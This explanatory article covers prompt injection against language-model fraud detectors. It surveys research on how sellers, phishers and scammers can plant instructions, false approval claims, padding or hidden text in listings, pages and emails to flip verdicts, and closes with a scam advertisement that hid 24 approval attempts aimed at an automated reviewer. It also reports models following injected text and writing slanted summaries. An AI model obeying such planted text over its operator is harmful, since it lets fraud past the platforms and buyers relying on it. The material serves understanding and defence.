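# Prompt injection against fraud detectors built on language models

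## What is a language-model fraud detector, and whose text does it read?

A fraud detector is an automated system that labels a listing, advertisement, message, web page or payment as fraudulent or legitimate. Marketplaces, advertising platforms, banks and email providers have long used such systems, built mostly from hand-written rules and statistical models. Some now add a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Gemini. An LLM reads a prompt, which is a sequence of text pieces called tokens, and generates a continuation. In a fraud detector, the prompt contains the operator's instructions and the material being checked. The continuation is a verdict, either a single word such as "scam" or a short structured answer with a label, a score and a reason.

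The suspect writes much of that material, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make the model depart from the task its operator set. A fraudulent seller usually can't send messages directly to the platform's model, but can put such text in a listing that the model examines. Researchers call this variant indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives instructions and evidence as one stream of tokens.

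### From submission to decision

Suppose a shop that opened last week lists a cordless drill at a third of the usual price. When the seller submits the listing, software first applies fixed rules, such as lists of banned goods and blocked email domains. A conventional statistical model, trained on past cases, then turns facts about the account and the price into a risk score. Both steps are fast and take little computing power, and in most designs they settle the easy cases. The drill listing is harder to settle because it breaks no rules, but the account is new and the price is low. It therefore goes to the language model, which reads the seller's wording. Depending on the verdict, the platform publishes the listing, rejects it, or queues it for a human reviewer, who may see the model's explanation alongside it.

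This design is typical and does not describe any particular company. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveys the published work and outlines much the same design, with fast scoring for routine decisions and language models reserved for hard cases, explanations and investigations. The designs in individual papers vary more. Gabani sorted 32 papers on fraud and content moderation by the language model's role. In ten, the model was a direct classifier or a tightly constrained scorer. In three, a faster component passed selected cases to a language model or a person. Three more used the model to summarise retrieved records for an analyst, and another three had it carry out an investigation in several steps. The remaining 13 covered other work such as audits, monitoring and offline data preparation. In some of the offline designs,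 the language model only enriches the data in advance, and a different model does the scoring.

The harm a wrong answer can do depends on where the model is used in the review process. If it only drafts notes for a reviewer, a wrong answer can mislead the reviewer. The model might instead be given the listings that are neither clearly fraudulent nor clearly legitimate, with the power to publish them on its own verdict. Those are the cases in which a fraudster has the most to gain from changing the verdict.

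### A seller-vetting prompt

Operators rarely publish their prompts, but Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) printed a realistic one in full in *Batch-of-Thought*. The team, from Duke University and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, used it in fraud-detection experiments on 1,793 online sellers whom domain experts had labelled.

The prompt assigns the model the role of a risk analyst at an e-commerce company. It defines a fraudulent seller broadly, as one who might engage in fraud, sell counterfeits, misrepresent products or provide poor customer service. It then supplies ten fields about the seller and one sample product, with rows of backticks marking where each field begins and ends. None of the fields bears directly on customer service. The model must answer five questions: whether the shop or company name suggests an established seller, whether the email domain suggests a professional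 business, whether it is reasonable for this shop to sell this product, whether the price is plausible for the category, and whether, taking everything together, the seller is fraudulent. The model may search the web for the questions on names, email and price.

The model must return its answer as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other software can read. The fields are a true-or-false label for fraud, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a written summary of the reasoning. For the drill shop, these might be "true", 0.8 and a paragraph about the price. Software can act on the label and score without anyone reading the summary.

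Sorting the information by who supplies it shows how lopsided the model's view is:

| Information | Who supplies it | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop name, company name | Seller, in free text | Yes |
| Product name, product description | Seller, in free text | Yes |
| Email domain | Seller, by choosing an address | Yes |
| Product categories | Seller, usually from a menu | Yes |
| Lowest and highest list price | Seller, as numbers | Yes |
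| Web search results | Outsiders, and sometimes the seller's own site | Only if the model searches |
| Customer reviews, reputation score | Buyers, through the platform | No |
| Account age, payment history, complaints, past enforcement | The platform's own records | No |

The seller supplies all ten fields. The product description matters most because it gives the seller the most room to write. Yang and colleagues left reputation, reviews, activity over time and enforcement outcomes out of their dataset, so their models had to judge sellers almost entirely on self-description. A working platform can also use evidence that a seller cannot type into a text box, such as account history. Google's Gemini models consider account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns when they review advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*.

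A prompt can also contain text from several sellers. In the paper's main method, a second model, the "Reflector", reviews the first model's answers for a group of sellers together, typically four, so that unusual cases are easier to spot by comparison.

### Why platforms want language models

*Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models* (Tran, Nguyen and Wilson, 2026) lists the weaknesses of older tools: human review does not scale, rules fail when sellers change their wording, and conventional models handle multiple languages poorly and need engineers to choose useful features by hand. A language model takes the text as it is and can also give a reason for its decision. This is useful because browser makers need a clear explanation before they block a shop's website (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, *ScamNet*, 2025).

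Speed and volume are also reasons to use language models to detect fraud. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads (ads that its software assembles from text the advertiser supplies) instantly and blocking harmful ones at submission, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Google says it does this because fraudsters now use generative AI to produce deceptive ads at scale. Newsday reported that the FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related scams in its latest Internet Crime Report, with losses above $893 million.

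### How well they do without an attack

Any measurement of an attack needs a baseline, which two rates describe. The detection rate is the share of fraudulent items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. The false positive rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because legitimate items far outnumber fraudulent ones on most platforms.

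Bitaab and colleagues measured both on fraudulent shopping websites, which take money and send a counterfeit or nothing. The prompt contained the site's address, page text and registration record. They compared general models with Beyond Phish, an earlier classifier built on hand-picked features, and with ScamNet, a small Llama 3 model from Meta that they trained further on labelled shops.

| Detector | Test sites | Detection rate | False positive rate |
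|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 2018–2021 | 91.26% | 11.23% |
| GPT-4, two examples in the prompt | 2018–2021 | 68.90% | 1.50% |
| Beyond Phish | 2018–2021 | 90.10% | 3.71% |
| ScamNet | 2018–2021 | 99.08% | 0.22% |
| Beyond Phish | 2024 | 22.35% | 7.50% |
| Llama 3, no further training | 2024 | 84.55% | 26.05% |
| ScamNet | 2024 | 95.59% | 0.57% |

Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 shops and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. At GPT-4's rates without examples, the detector would catch about 913 frauds and wrongly flag about 11,100 honest shops. At ScamNet's 2024 rates, it would catch about 956 and wrongly flag about 560. Both would catch most of the fraud, but only ScamNet's review queue would be short enough for people to plausibly work through. The 2024 rows also provide the best argument for language models in this field, because the trained language model still performed well on newer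 sites, while the older classifier's performance fell sharply.

Simpler tools can still match language models on simple tasks. Tran and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 to separate illicit from other marketplace text and got 89% accuracy. A support vector machine, a conventional classifier working from weighted word counts, got 90%, a difference of about four of the 418 test texts. The language model was better at sorting the material into 40 specific categories, especially rare ones. The texts came from hidden sites on the Tor network, where sellers probably have less reason to disguise their goods than on an ordinary marketplace, so the results may overstate how accurate every model in the comparison would be elsewhere.

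Messages are harder to classify than these figures suggest, mainly because models without special training tend to label clean ones as scams. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,742 real samples, which they had to label as scam, clean or uncertain. The best setups got about 64 to 65% right. Part of the shortfall comes from the "uncertain" label, which covers cases that even expert annotators could not settle from the text. The strongest model under a plain prompt recognised 92% of the scams but only 58% of the clean messages. The small Llama 3 model labelled nearly everything a scam, recognising 98.5% of the scams and 2% of the clean messages. As with the shopping sites, the language models generalised to new data better than the specialised classifier. On about 60,000 samples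 from a security company, a trained BERT classifier (BERT is a smaller, older kind of text model) fell from 59% to 39%, while the larger Llama 3.1 stayed near 60%.

Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, ran a larger test on 175,430 scam conversations reported by Reddit users and a comparison set of ordinary chats. They asked four models, including GPT-5, whether each text looked like a scam. The worst false positive rate was 60.2%, from a model that its makers had tuned specifically for fraud. The other three flagged far fewer ordinary chats but missed more scams, up to 18.8%. Production spam filters usually keep both errors below 1%. The hardest scams to detect were "wrong number" messages, which open with a harmless remark to a stranger, so the first text shows little sign of fraud. GPT-5's interface also rejected 6,149 of the scam messages as inappropriate content,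 which leaves a platform to decide how to handle items with no verdict.

The models were weaker still on the seller data from *Batch-of-Thought*. Three models, judging one seller at a time with web search, reached 63 to 69% accuracy. Answering "fraud" every time would have scored 58.8%, the share of sellers in the set who were fraudulent. Comparing sellers side by side raised the best result to 77%. The same three models, judging one item at a time, scored 80 to 95% on text-message spam. The wording of a scam message often reveals the fraud, but a dishonest shop can describe a drill in the same words as an honest one.

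Most of these models were already old when the studies appeared. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better on these tasks, but how much better is unknown. In several of the comparisons, training on labelled examples also affected the results more than the choice of general model did, though the fraud-tuned model's result in Lu and Butler's test is a reason not to rely on such training.

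These errors can make the attack success rate, the main measure of an attack, hard to interpret. This rate is the share of attacked items on which the attack succeeds under a study's own definition. If success means only that a fraudulent item passes as legitimate, an attack that had no effect on GPT-4 prompted with two examples would still appear to succeed about 31% of the time, because the detector misses that share of fraudulent shops anyway. Studies can avoid this problem by attacking only items the detector had previously caught, or by also reporting the miss rate without the attack.

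### Payments leave less room to write

Card payments and transfers reach a model as rows of numbers and codes, such as an amount, a time, a card type and a billing region. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) turned such rows into prompts and tested six language models on four public datasets. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of frauds flagged. The language models scored between 0.00 and 0.14, while TabM, a neural network built for tables, scored between 0.66 and 0.92.

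One fraudulent payment in the paper was for about $12, made by credit card with a Gmail address and no billing address. The model rated its risk 2 out of 5 because the sum was small and the email provider reputable. When Tan and colleagues added similar past payments and their outcomes to the prompt, the rating rose to 4. This technique improved every model, and in a few cases a model matched conventional classifiers, but most still performed worse than the best of these classifiers.

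Banks therefore have little reason to use a plainly prompted language model to score transactions, and the payer would have little room to write instructions to one. In the $12 example, the only text the payer wrote was an email address, and the model was given only the provider. The risk returns at the next stage, when someone investigates. Gabani notes that legitimate case records can contain text an attacker controls, and describes one system for investigating card fraud that mixes trusted structured evidence with untrusted free text. A transfer reference or an email in the case file would be enough to include the suspect's words in the model's input.

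### Fraud that passes review anyway

Fraudulent advertisements can pass screening without injected text. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University spent a year building AdLens, a tool for finding deceptive software advertisements in Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public ad archive. The team collected 188,000 software advertisements and checked them in two stages, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. A similarity search that needed little computation picked out advertisements likely to be deceptive, and a panel of models then examined them. The panel included models from Google's own Gemma family, according to Antipov (2026) in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*.

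Researchers found thousands of deceptive advertisements that had slipped past Google's safeguards, according to NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Deceptive Ads Evade Google's Safeguards, Study Finds*. Some were fake virus warnings, an ordinary deception aimed at the person looking at the screen. People in Europe may have seen the advertisements up to 100 million times, according to Jaroszewski's *Fałszywe reklamy w Google. Coś tu się nie zgadza*. Some advertisements, or the web domains behind them, kept running after the researchers reported them to Google.

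Google reports much better results. It says that in 2025 it blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements, suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, and stopped more than 99% of violating advertisements before they ran. Google's figures and the AdLens findings can both be true. If the percentage refers to the 8.3 billion, up to 83 million advertisements still ran before Google removed them. Google can also count only the violations it eventually finds, while AdLens searched for those Google had missed. According to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026), the VAB objects that Google has not reported how long scam advertisements stayed up or how many people saw them. The VAB is a trade group that promotes television advertising, so it has its own interest in the matter.

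When a fraudulent advertisement appears on a platform, researchers studying injection therefore cannot tell from that alone why it passed. The reviewing model may have followed injected instructions, made an ordinary error, or never seen the advertisement.

### What platforms disclose

Companies already use language models to detect fraud. Topcuoglu and colleagues, some of whom work at the security company Gen Digital, write that vendors have built them into email gateways, browser extensions and fraud-monitoring dashboards. Google says Gemini is part of its advertisement review. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Using New AI Model To Catch Fraudulent Advertisers* reports that Google also uses a separate model, ALF, to spot fraudulent advertisers, and that ALF raised detection by more than 40 percentage points and reached 99.8% precision on certain policies. Precision is the share of flagged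 cases that really are violations.

None of these statements describes what happens after the language model gives a verdict. Injected text could achieve much more if a "legitimate" verdict were enough to publish an advertisement than if it only slightly changed a score that also depends on account history.

The research literature does not fill the gap. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation in Gabani's survey reported time per decision, cost per decision in dollars, or calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Calibration matters for prompts like the seller-vetting one, which asks for a confidence score that a platform might compare with a threshold. Only one source gave evidence on deployment or running time that Gabani could verify. Reporting was somewhat better in content moderation, where 4 of 14 sources covered efficiency or cost.

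The survey is limited because Gabani worked alone, froze the main collection in May 2026, and covered little bank fraud. Gabani also searched for production systems more deliberately in moderation than in fraud, which may explain part of the contrast between the two fields. Gabani's explanation for the shortage is still plausible: platforms find it hard to publish how their defences work without helping the people they defend against. Most of the fraud papers included no adversarial testing, and Gabani found no test of a complete fraud-review process that combined several kinds of attack.

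## How can text in a listing change the verdict?

A fraud detector has to let the listing affect the verdict, since a detector that gave the same answer whatever the seller wrote would be useless. Prompt injection exploits that dependence. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the arrangement a short notation. Let s be the operator's instruction, x the listing and f the language model. The detector's software joins the two texts end to end, an operation written ⊕, and the model returns

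f(s ⊕ x)

For the cordless drill, s is the seller-vetting prompt with its five questions and required fields, x is what the seller typed, and f(s ⊕ x) is the JSON verdict. The seller can't change s or f, but can replace x with an altered version, x̃, so that the model returns f(s ⊕ x̃) instead.

A task, in this account, is an instruction together with the data it applies to. The operator's task is the target task. The attacker has another one in mind, the injected task, with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. An attack is any method A that builds the altered text out of these pieces:

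x̃ = A(x, sᵉ, xᵉ)

It counts as prompt injection if the application "accomplishes an injected task instead of the target task".

The attacker needs little inside knowledge. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker knows that the application uses a language model, but not how the prompt s is worded, whether it includes worked examples, or which model the operator chose. Keeping the prompt secret therefore doesn't rule out an attack. The attacker may only want to change the label, such as from "spam" to "non-spam", or may want a completely different kind of answer, such as a summary of a document instead of a label.

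Fraud detectors are exposed to both instructions and lies, but this definition fits only instructions well. If the drill seller writes an instruction to label the shop legitimate and the model complies, it has carried out the seller's task. If the seller instead falsely writes that the platform has already vetted the shop, a model that accepts the claim is still answering the operator's question, but gets it wrong.

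### Nothing in the text reliably shows who wrote it

The software holds the operator's text s and the seller's text x separately, then joins them into one sequence of tokens for the model. Joining them discards the record of who wrote which part, so the model has to infer from the tokens which parts to act on.

Older technologies had the same weakness. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so someone could operate the switch by whistling into a phone. This stopped working in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases also used to run fragments of SQL, the language of database commands, that attackers typed into web forms. Prepared statements solved this by sending the command and the data separately.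 *StruQ* (2024), a paper on defences, groups the usual way of calling a language model with the older, unsafe kind of database access, because both mix control and data in a single string.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that the remedy used for databases will work for language models. A database engine distinguishes commands from data, so programmers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some tokens as data or train the model to give instructions priority, but the underlying system still doesn't distinguish the two. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, that language models lack an explicit separation. They proposed a formal measure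 of separation because the field had no established one.

Operators put markers in their prompts. The seller-vetting prompt, for example, sets off each field with rows of backticks, but a seller can type backticks too. Chat models have stronger markers called role tags, which are special markers that the provider's software inserts to show whether a passage comes from the operator (the "system" role), the user, the model itself or a tool, such as a program that fetches web pages. These tags are the best candidate in the sequence for certifying who wrote a passage.

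In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role tags determine which role a model assigns to text. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then wrapped messages from real users in tool tags. If the tags determined the role, the probe should have identified these messages as "tool" almost always. Instead, across four models, it gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and never gave "tool" more than 20%. The style of the text affected the result more than the tag did. Even a plain statement about who was speaking changed the result.

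This internal confusion was associated with more successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make a model leak a file, 2% succeeded in the group where the model registered the injected text least strongly as the user's, and 70% in the group where it did so most strongly. In a separate experiment, the injected text imitated a different trusted speaker. Rephrasing it to remove the imitation but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a phishing email whose added text posed as the AI system's own narration, so at least one criminal seems to have had a similar idea.

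The probes also showed that the further a passage in the operator's prompt is from the start, the less it registers as coming from the operator. Adding more system tags didn't fix this. Instructions near the end of a long prompt may therefore carry less authority.

Ye and colleagues probed open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the best commercial models may distinguish between speakers better. A model can also resist an attack without identifying who wrote it, by recognising a pattern it learned in training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist attacks mostly in this second way, which would explain why models that do well on standard tests still fail against people who keep changing their wording.

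### One listing, three routes

The drill listing can show what may go wrong. In schematic form it reads:

> Cordless drill, two batteries, free delivery. Price: [about a third of the usual]. [ADDED TEXT]

Without the last part, the model flags the shop as fraudulent. The table fills the final bracket in four ways.

| Added text | What the model does | What the software receives |
|---|---|---|
| [instruction to return a particular verdict] | Follows the seller's instruction | A valid verdict of "legitimate" |
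| [false claim that the shop has passed a check] | Answers the operator's question and counts the claim as evidence | A valid verdict of "legitimate" |
| [paragraphs of harmless text on another subject] | Answers the operator's question about a listing that now looks mostly harmless | A valid verdict of "legitimate" |
| [text that provokes a refusal, a different format or an endless answer] | Gives no usable answer | A refusal, an unreadable reply or nothing |

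In the first row, which is the case the formal definition describes, the model follows the added text as an instruction. The damage can extend beyond the label, because the seller-vetting prompt also asks for a written summary, and a human reviewer may rely on it. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) uploaded documents with one planted instruction each to seven chatbot services and asked for a summary. Instructions to describe the document misleadingly worked on five of the seven, more than instructions to refuse, to give an unrelated answer or to send the reader elsewhere. A slanted summary is also harder for a reviewer to notice than an absurd one. The test was small and used services as they were in 2025, and two of them resisted every instruction.

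The next two rows cover text that the model treats as evidence. A false pretext is an untrue claim that makes fraudulent content look legitimate. The model can't disregard every claim that favours the seller, because honest sellers also write that they are authorised dealers or that a product carries a guarantee, and the prompt requires the model to judge whether such claims are plausible. The platform's own records would show whether a check had taken place, but the seller-vetting prompt doesn't include them.

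Benign padding makes suspicious phrases a smaller share of what the model reads, without making any claim. A few such phrases among several paragraphs of ordinary prose can look like a minor oddity.

Instructions and evidence can be hard to tell apart. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) tested an intermediate case on spam and other classifiers. The added text supplies a false rule for deciding, but doesn't change the task or demand a particular label. A model that applies the rule can be seen as following the attacker's instruction or as merely using false information about what counts as spam.

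In the last row, pipeline disruption, the detector returns no verdict, so whether the listing appears depends on how the surrounding software handles unjudged listings. If the software lets them through, the listing appears just as if it had been judged legitimate. If it fails closed, meaning that it holds them for review, the seller gains only a delay, though enough held listings could fill the review queue. Operators have to choose between these policies even if nobody attacks them, because some scams cause a model to refuse without any injected text, as Lu and Butler found with GPT-5.

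A single text can affect the detector in several ways. When the text requests a different output format, the model follows that instruction and the changed output disrupts the pipeline. The text may also cause a refusal without the model following any instruction, because certain material can trigger the model's safety training or a separate content filter.

### Five published classes

Phishing sites imitate a known brand to collect passwords or card numbers. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) has the most detailed classification of attacks in the fraud field, and it sorts attacks on language-model phishing detectors by the effect the attacker wants.

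| Class | Name in the paper | Effect sought |
|---|---|---|
| False pretext | Legitimate Pretexting | The model takes the page for something harmless, such as a teaching, research or training exercise |
| Changed role | Role Hijacking | The model judges as someone else would, or by a weaker standard |
| Provoked refusal | Safety Policy Triggering | The model or a filter around it declines to process the page |
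| Corrupted output format | Tool/Function Hijacking | The answer arrives in a form that the next program can't read |
| Exhausted budget | Content Flooding/Distraction | The model spends so much computation that the check becomes slow, costly or incomplete |

False pretexts work by getting the model to believe a false claim, and changed roles work by getting it to obey the injected text. The other three classes disrupt the pipeline. Koide and colleagues also describe two supporting techniques that serve no separate goal but make the five classes more effective. One keeps people from noticing the text, and the other makes the page's content harder to distinguish from the operator's instructions.

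False pretexts were generally the most effective class in the tests. Koide and colleagues say these work because models tend to treat the framing as evidence of legitimacy. That explanation doesn't fit well with the usual view of prompt injection as a model following an attacker's instructions, which is also how they describe it.

Provoked refusal exploits a safety mechanism. A model that has learned to refuse suspicious or offensive material may refuse to process pages it should report. Making a model more cautious in general could therefore make these attacks easier, unless the software treats a refusal as a warning.

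A corrupted answer format can defeat even a detector that has found signs of phishing. In several of the successful attacks, the written explanation still listed such signs, and a person reading it would have caught the site, but the program reading the label could not use the structured answer. The paper counts any result other than a clear "phishing" label as a success for the attacker, including refusals and malformed answers. That is reasonable if a site without a verdict stays up, but it overstates the attacker's success if the detector blocks such sites by default.

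Injected text can also affect steps before the final verdict. Some phishing detectors first ask a model which brand a page imitates, then compare the page's web address with that brand's real one. Koide and colleagues found that added text could make models name the wrong brand, or an organisation that doesn't exist. The detector then relies on that wrong name in its comparison, even if the injected text doesn't affect the comparison step itself.

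The five classes need some adapting for a marketplace. A phisher controls the whole website, including its code and address, while a seller fills in a form that the platform designed. A claim to be a security exercise might explain away a fake login page, but it makes little sense in a listing for a cheap drill, where a seller would more naturally claim some earlier approval. The classes also leave out benign padding, although it is an obvious option for a seller with a long description field.

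### What the model reads and the visitor doesn't

A phisher can add text to a site to influence the detector, but the site still has to fool its victims, and a paragraph addressed to a machine would put many of them off. Attackers can get around this through what Koide and colleagues call perceptual asymmetry, meaning that a model may read text that a human visitor does not notice. The detector typically processes the page's source, a screenshot and the address, while a visitor looks at the few parts of the page that matter for signing in.

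Koide and colleagues measured how the models responded to the text, so that part of the claim has good evidence. They inferred from earlier research on attention that visitors would miss the text, which is plausible, but they did not test it on people.

Email has the same asymmetry. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports that language models often process a message and its source code without distinguishing what the recipient can see from what is hidden, unless someone has trained or instructed them to ignore the hidden parts. Barracuda sells email security, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the weakness follows from how these detectors receive their input.

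Better models aren't necessarily less vulnerable to injected text. Koide and colleagues found that models with weak vision sometimes escaped attacks placed in the visible page because they failed to read the text, while models with better vision read it and could act on it. Better vision helps a model recognise a forged logo, but it also exposes the model to more of the forger's text.

Hiding text from buyers matters less for false pretexts than for the other routes. A claim that a shop has passed a check can be visible to buyers, and it may reassure them as well as influence the model's verdict. An instruction to a machine or several paragraphs of filler would look strange to a buyer, so the seller has more reason to hide them. Marketplaces usually control how a listing appears, which should make hiding text harder there than on a website.

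### Does padding count as prompt injection?

Email security companies use different names for adding long passages of irrelevant text to phishing emails. Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security call it indirect prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media*. They describe one email with text copied from a real shop's newsletter and another with text from a romance novel. Barracuda calls much the same practice "text salting" and traces it to tricks against older spam filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* covered Sublime's findings and contrasted the dummy text with commands to ignore earlier instructions.

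The older practice is well documented. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied it in 2005 on filters trained with 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One of the two filters was naive Bayes, then the most popular kind. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the results:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

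The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word occurs more often in spam and negative if it occurs more often in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message whose score exceeds a threshold. Because the score is a sum, a spammer can keep every word that has a positive weight and offset those weights by adding words with negative ones.

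Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam sat 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 then covers 1% of the distance, and a hundred such words get the message through. The number needed depended on which words the spammer added. Random dictionary words backfired because spammers already used them so often that they had become a sign of spam. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Far fewer were needed when the words were much more frequent in ordinary writing than in spam. With the best list for each filter, 112 were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against the other filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed about 30 words.

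Graham-Cumming reached a similar view a year later after reviewing the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Graham-Cumming's own earlier experiment with random words got 0.04% of the altered spam delivered. Carefully chosen words could work, and feedback to the spammer made attacks much stronger, but regular retraining and cutting off the feedback defeated most of them. Graham-Cumming also quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who objected in 2002 that spammers can't know the most innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends, because they differ for every recipient. This protects a filter trained on one person's mail, but not the filters that Lowd and Meek tested, which served all users alike, and presumably not a language model that judges every listing on a platform.

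Padding a listing with harmless text has the same purpose against a language model, but no formula can show how much text would change the verdict, because the model gives no word a fixed weight and each sentence's effect depends on the text around it. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, expected coherent sentences to mislead such models better than loose words, since the models take word order into account. Their experiment can't show whether this is true, because the filters, built on the small models GPT-2 and BERT, read only the first 32 tokens of each message. Text placed at the front could push the spam past that limit.

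Barracuda notes that attackers can now also use a language model to write the padding. It can generate endless ordinary paragraphs at no cost, different in every email, which makes the padding harder to recognise from earlier cases.

The other routes didn't work on the old filters, so moving to language models added new weaknesses while leaving the old one in place. A naive Bayes filter can't follow an instruction because it can't process one as an instruction. A claim that a message has already passed a check would affect the score only through the weights of its words. The filter always returns a number, so no text could make it refuse or answer in the wrong format.

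The seller's command to return "legitimate" would fail against a model that kept s and x perfectly apart and never acted on an instruction in x. Padding could still succeed, because padding is data, and the model's job is to weigh the data. So padding doesn't depend on the confusion between instructions and data that gives prompt injection its name. It also doesn't meet Liu and colleagues' definition, since the model performs only the operator's task. Bertiger and Wescott come close to conceding this when they describe the resulting decision as wrong but "well within the bounds of its design".

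There is a case for counting padding as prompt injection. Padding enters through the same fields as injected instructions, exploits the same difference between what the model reads and what the recipient sees, and benefits the fraudster in the same way. David C's definition would also cover it. Under that definition, the fault lies with developers who combine their instructions with untrusted content and then trust the answer as if a firm boundary separated the two, whether or not the content contains a command.

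Still, padding is better described as evasion, and "text salting" is a more accurate name for it than "prompt injection". The label affects the statistics, because prompt injection looks common in email if padding counts and rare if it doesn't. It also affects defence, since a tool that searches a message for instructions will find none in padding such as a chapter of a romance novel.

False pretexts are harder to classify. They too would still work against a detector that perfectly separated instructions from data, and by the strict definition they are ordinary lies. But a false claim that a listing has already passed review is about the detector's own work and is written for the detector to read. Researchers generally call this prompt injection, and the label is less misleading here than it is for padding.

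### A verdict is enough

Much of the research on prompt injection concerns agents, which are language models that can act through tools: sending email, running programs, moving files. An attacker hijacks an agent to make it do something the user never asked for. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection* separates that aim from the one that matters for a fraud detector, which is to turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. (It calls the first "direct" and the second "indirect", which is not how most researchers use those words.)

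The usual advice for agents is to limit what they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger harmful actions. For example, an email assistant can be blocked from sending anything after it has opened a stranger's message. It can still summarise the message, which is most of what its user wanted.

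Removing a fraud detector's tools may not prevent the attack. Without web search, stored files or any other tool, the model can still output the word "legitimate", which is all the seller wants. Other software then publishes the listing. David C gives a similar example of prompt injection, in which a recruiter's model scores job applications and a candidate adds text to a CV to get through. There too, the model only has to give a favourable score.

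David C also passes on a rule for agents: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Sellers cannot approve their own listings, so under this rule a model that has read a listing could not approve it either. It could recommend a verdict, but another part of the system would have to make the decision. This rules out letting the model clear doubtful listings by itself, which is the most appealing design for saving labour.

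Prompt injection can do more damage when the detector has tools. David C puts the possible damage at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, and a model that investigates payments may be able to open customer records. A detector without tools exposes much less. Each successful injection lets through one item, although Koide and colleagues point out that attackers can reuse a short piece of text on many sites.

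A changed verdict is also harder to spot than a hijacked agent. An agent that uploads a private file to a stranger's server leaves a record of something it should never do. A detector often answers "legitimate", usually correctly, so a manipulated answer looks the same in the logs as a correct one or an ordinary mistake. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts to get their wording right. A detector without tools makes no such calls, but refusals and malformed answers could be similar warning signs.

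Those repeated attempts are easier on a marketplace than they were in email. The spam research found that attacks became far stronger once the sender could learn which messages got through, and Graham-Cumming advised denying spammers that knowledge. A marketplace can hardly do the same, because a seller can check whether the drill is on sale.

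## Has this been tried on working systems?

Fraudsters have already put text meant for automated reviewers in at least one scam advertisement and several phishing emails, but it is unclear whether any of it worked. As of early December 2026, no confirmed case of prompt injection getting a fraud approved seems to have become public. Confirming one would require evidence that the detector read the text and would have flagged the same item without it, and none of the published cases includes both.

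### The "military glasses" advertisement

The most elaborate known attempt was on a web page selling "military glasses". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, first reported the page in December 2025 and described it at length in *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The page advertised the glasses with a fake discount and made-up reader comments, and its purchase button led to a checkout on another site. It also contained text, hidden from visitors and addressed to an automated advertisement reviewer, in which Unit 42 counted 24 attempts to get the page approved.

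In some attempts, the scammer told the reviewer to replace its instructions and approve the advertisement. In others, the scammer falsely claimed that a compliance team had already checked it. In at least one, the scammer tried to pass off a forged approval as part of the structured data around it. Making much the same demand in many ways increased the chance that at least one copy would get past a security filter and reach the model.

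About three quarters of the pages with injected text in Unit 42's data had only one injected prompt. The glasses page had several, and its code labels them by layer and method. It's odd that a scammer would leave those labels in. The page may have been partly a trial of different methods, or the scammer may have copied a ready-made set, but Unit 42 doesn't discuss either possibility in its report.

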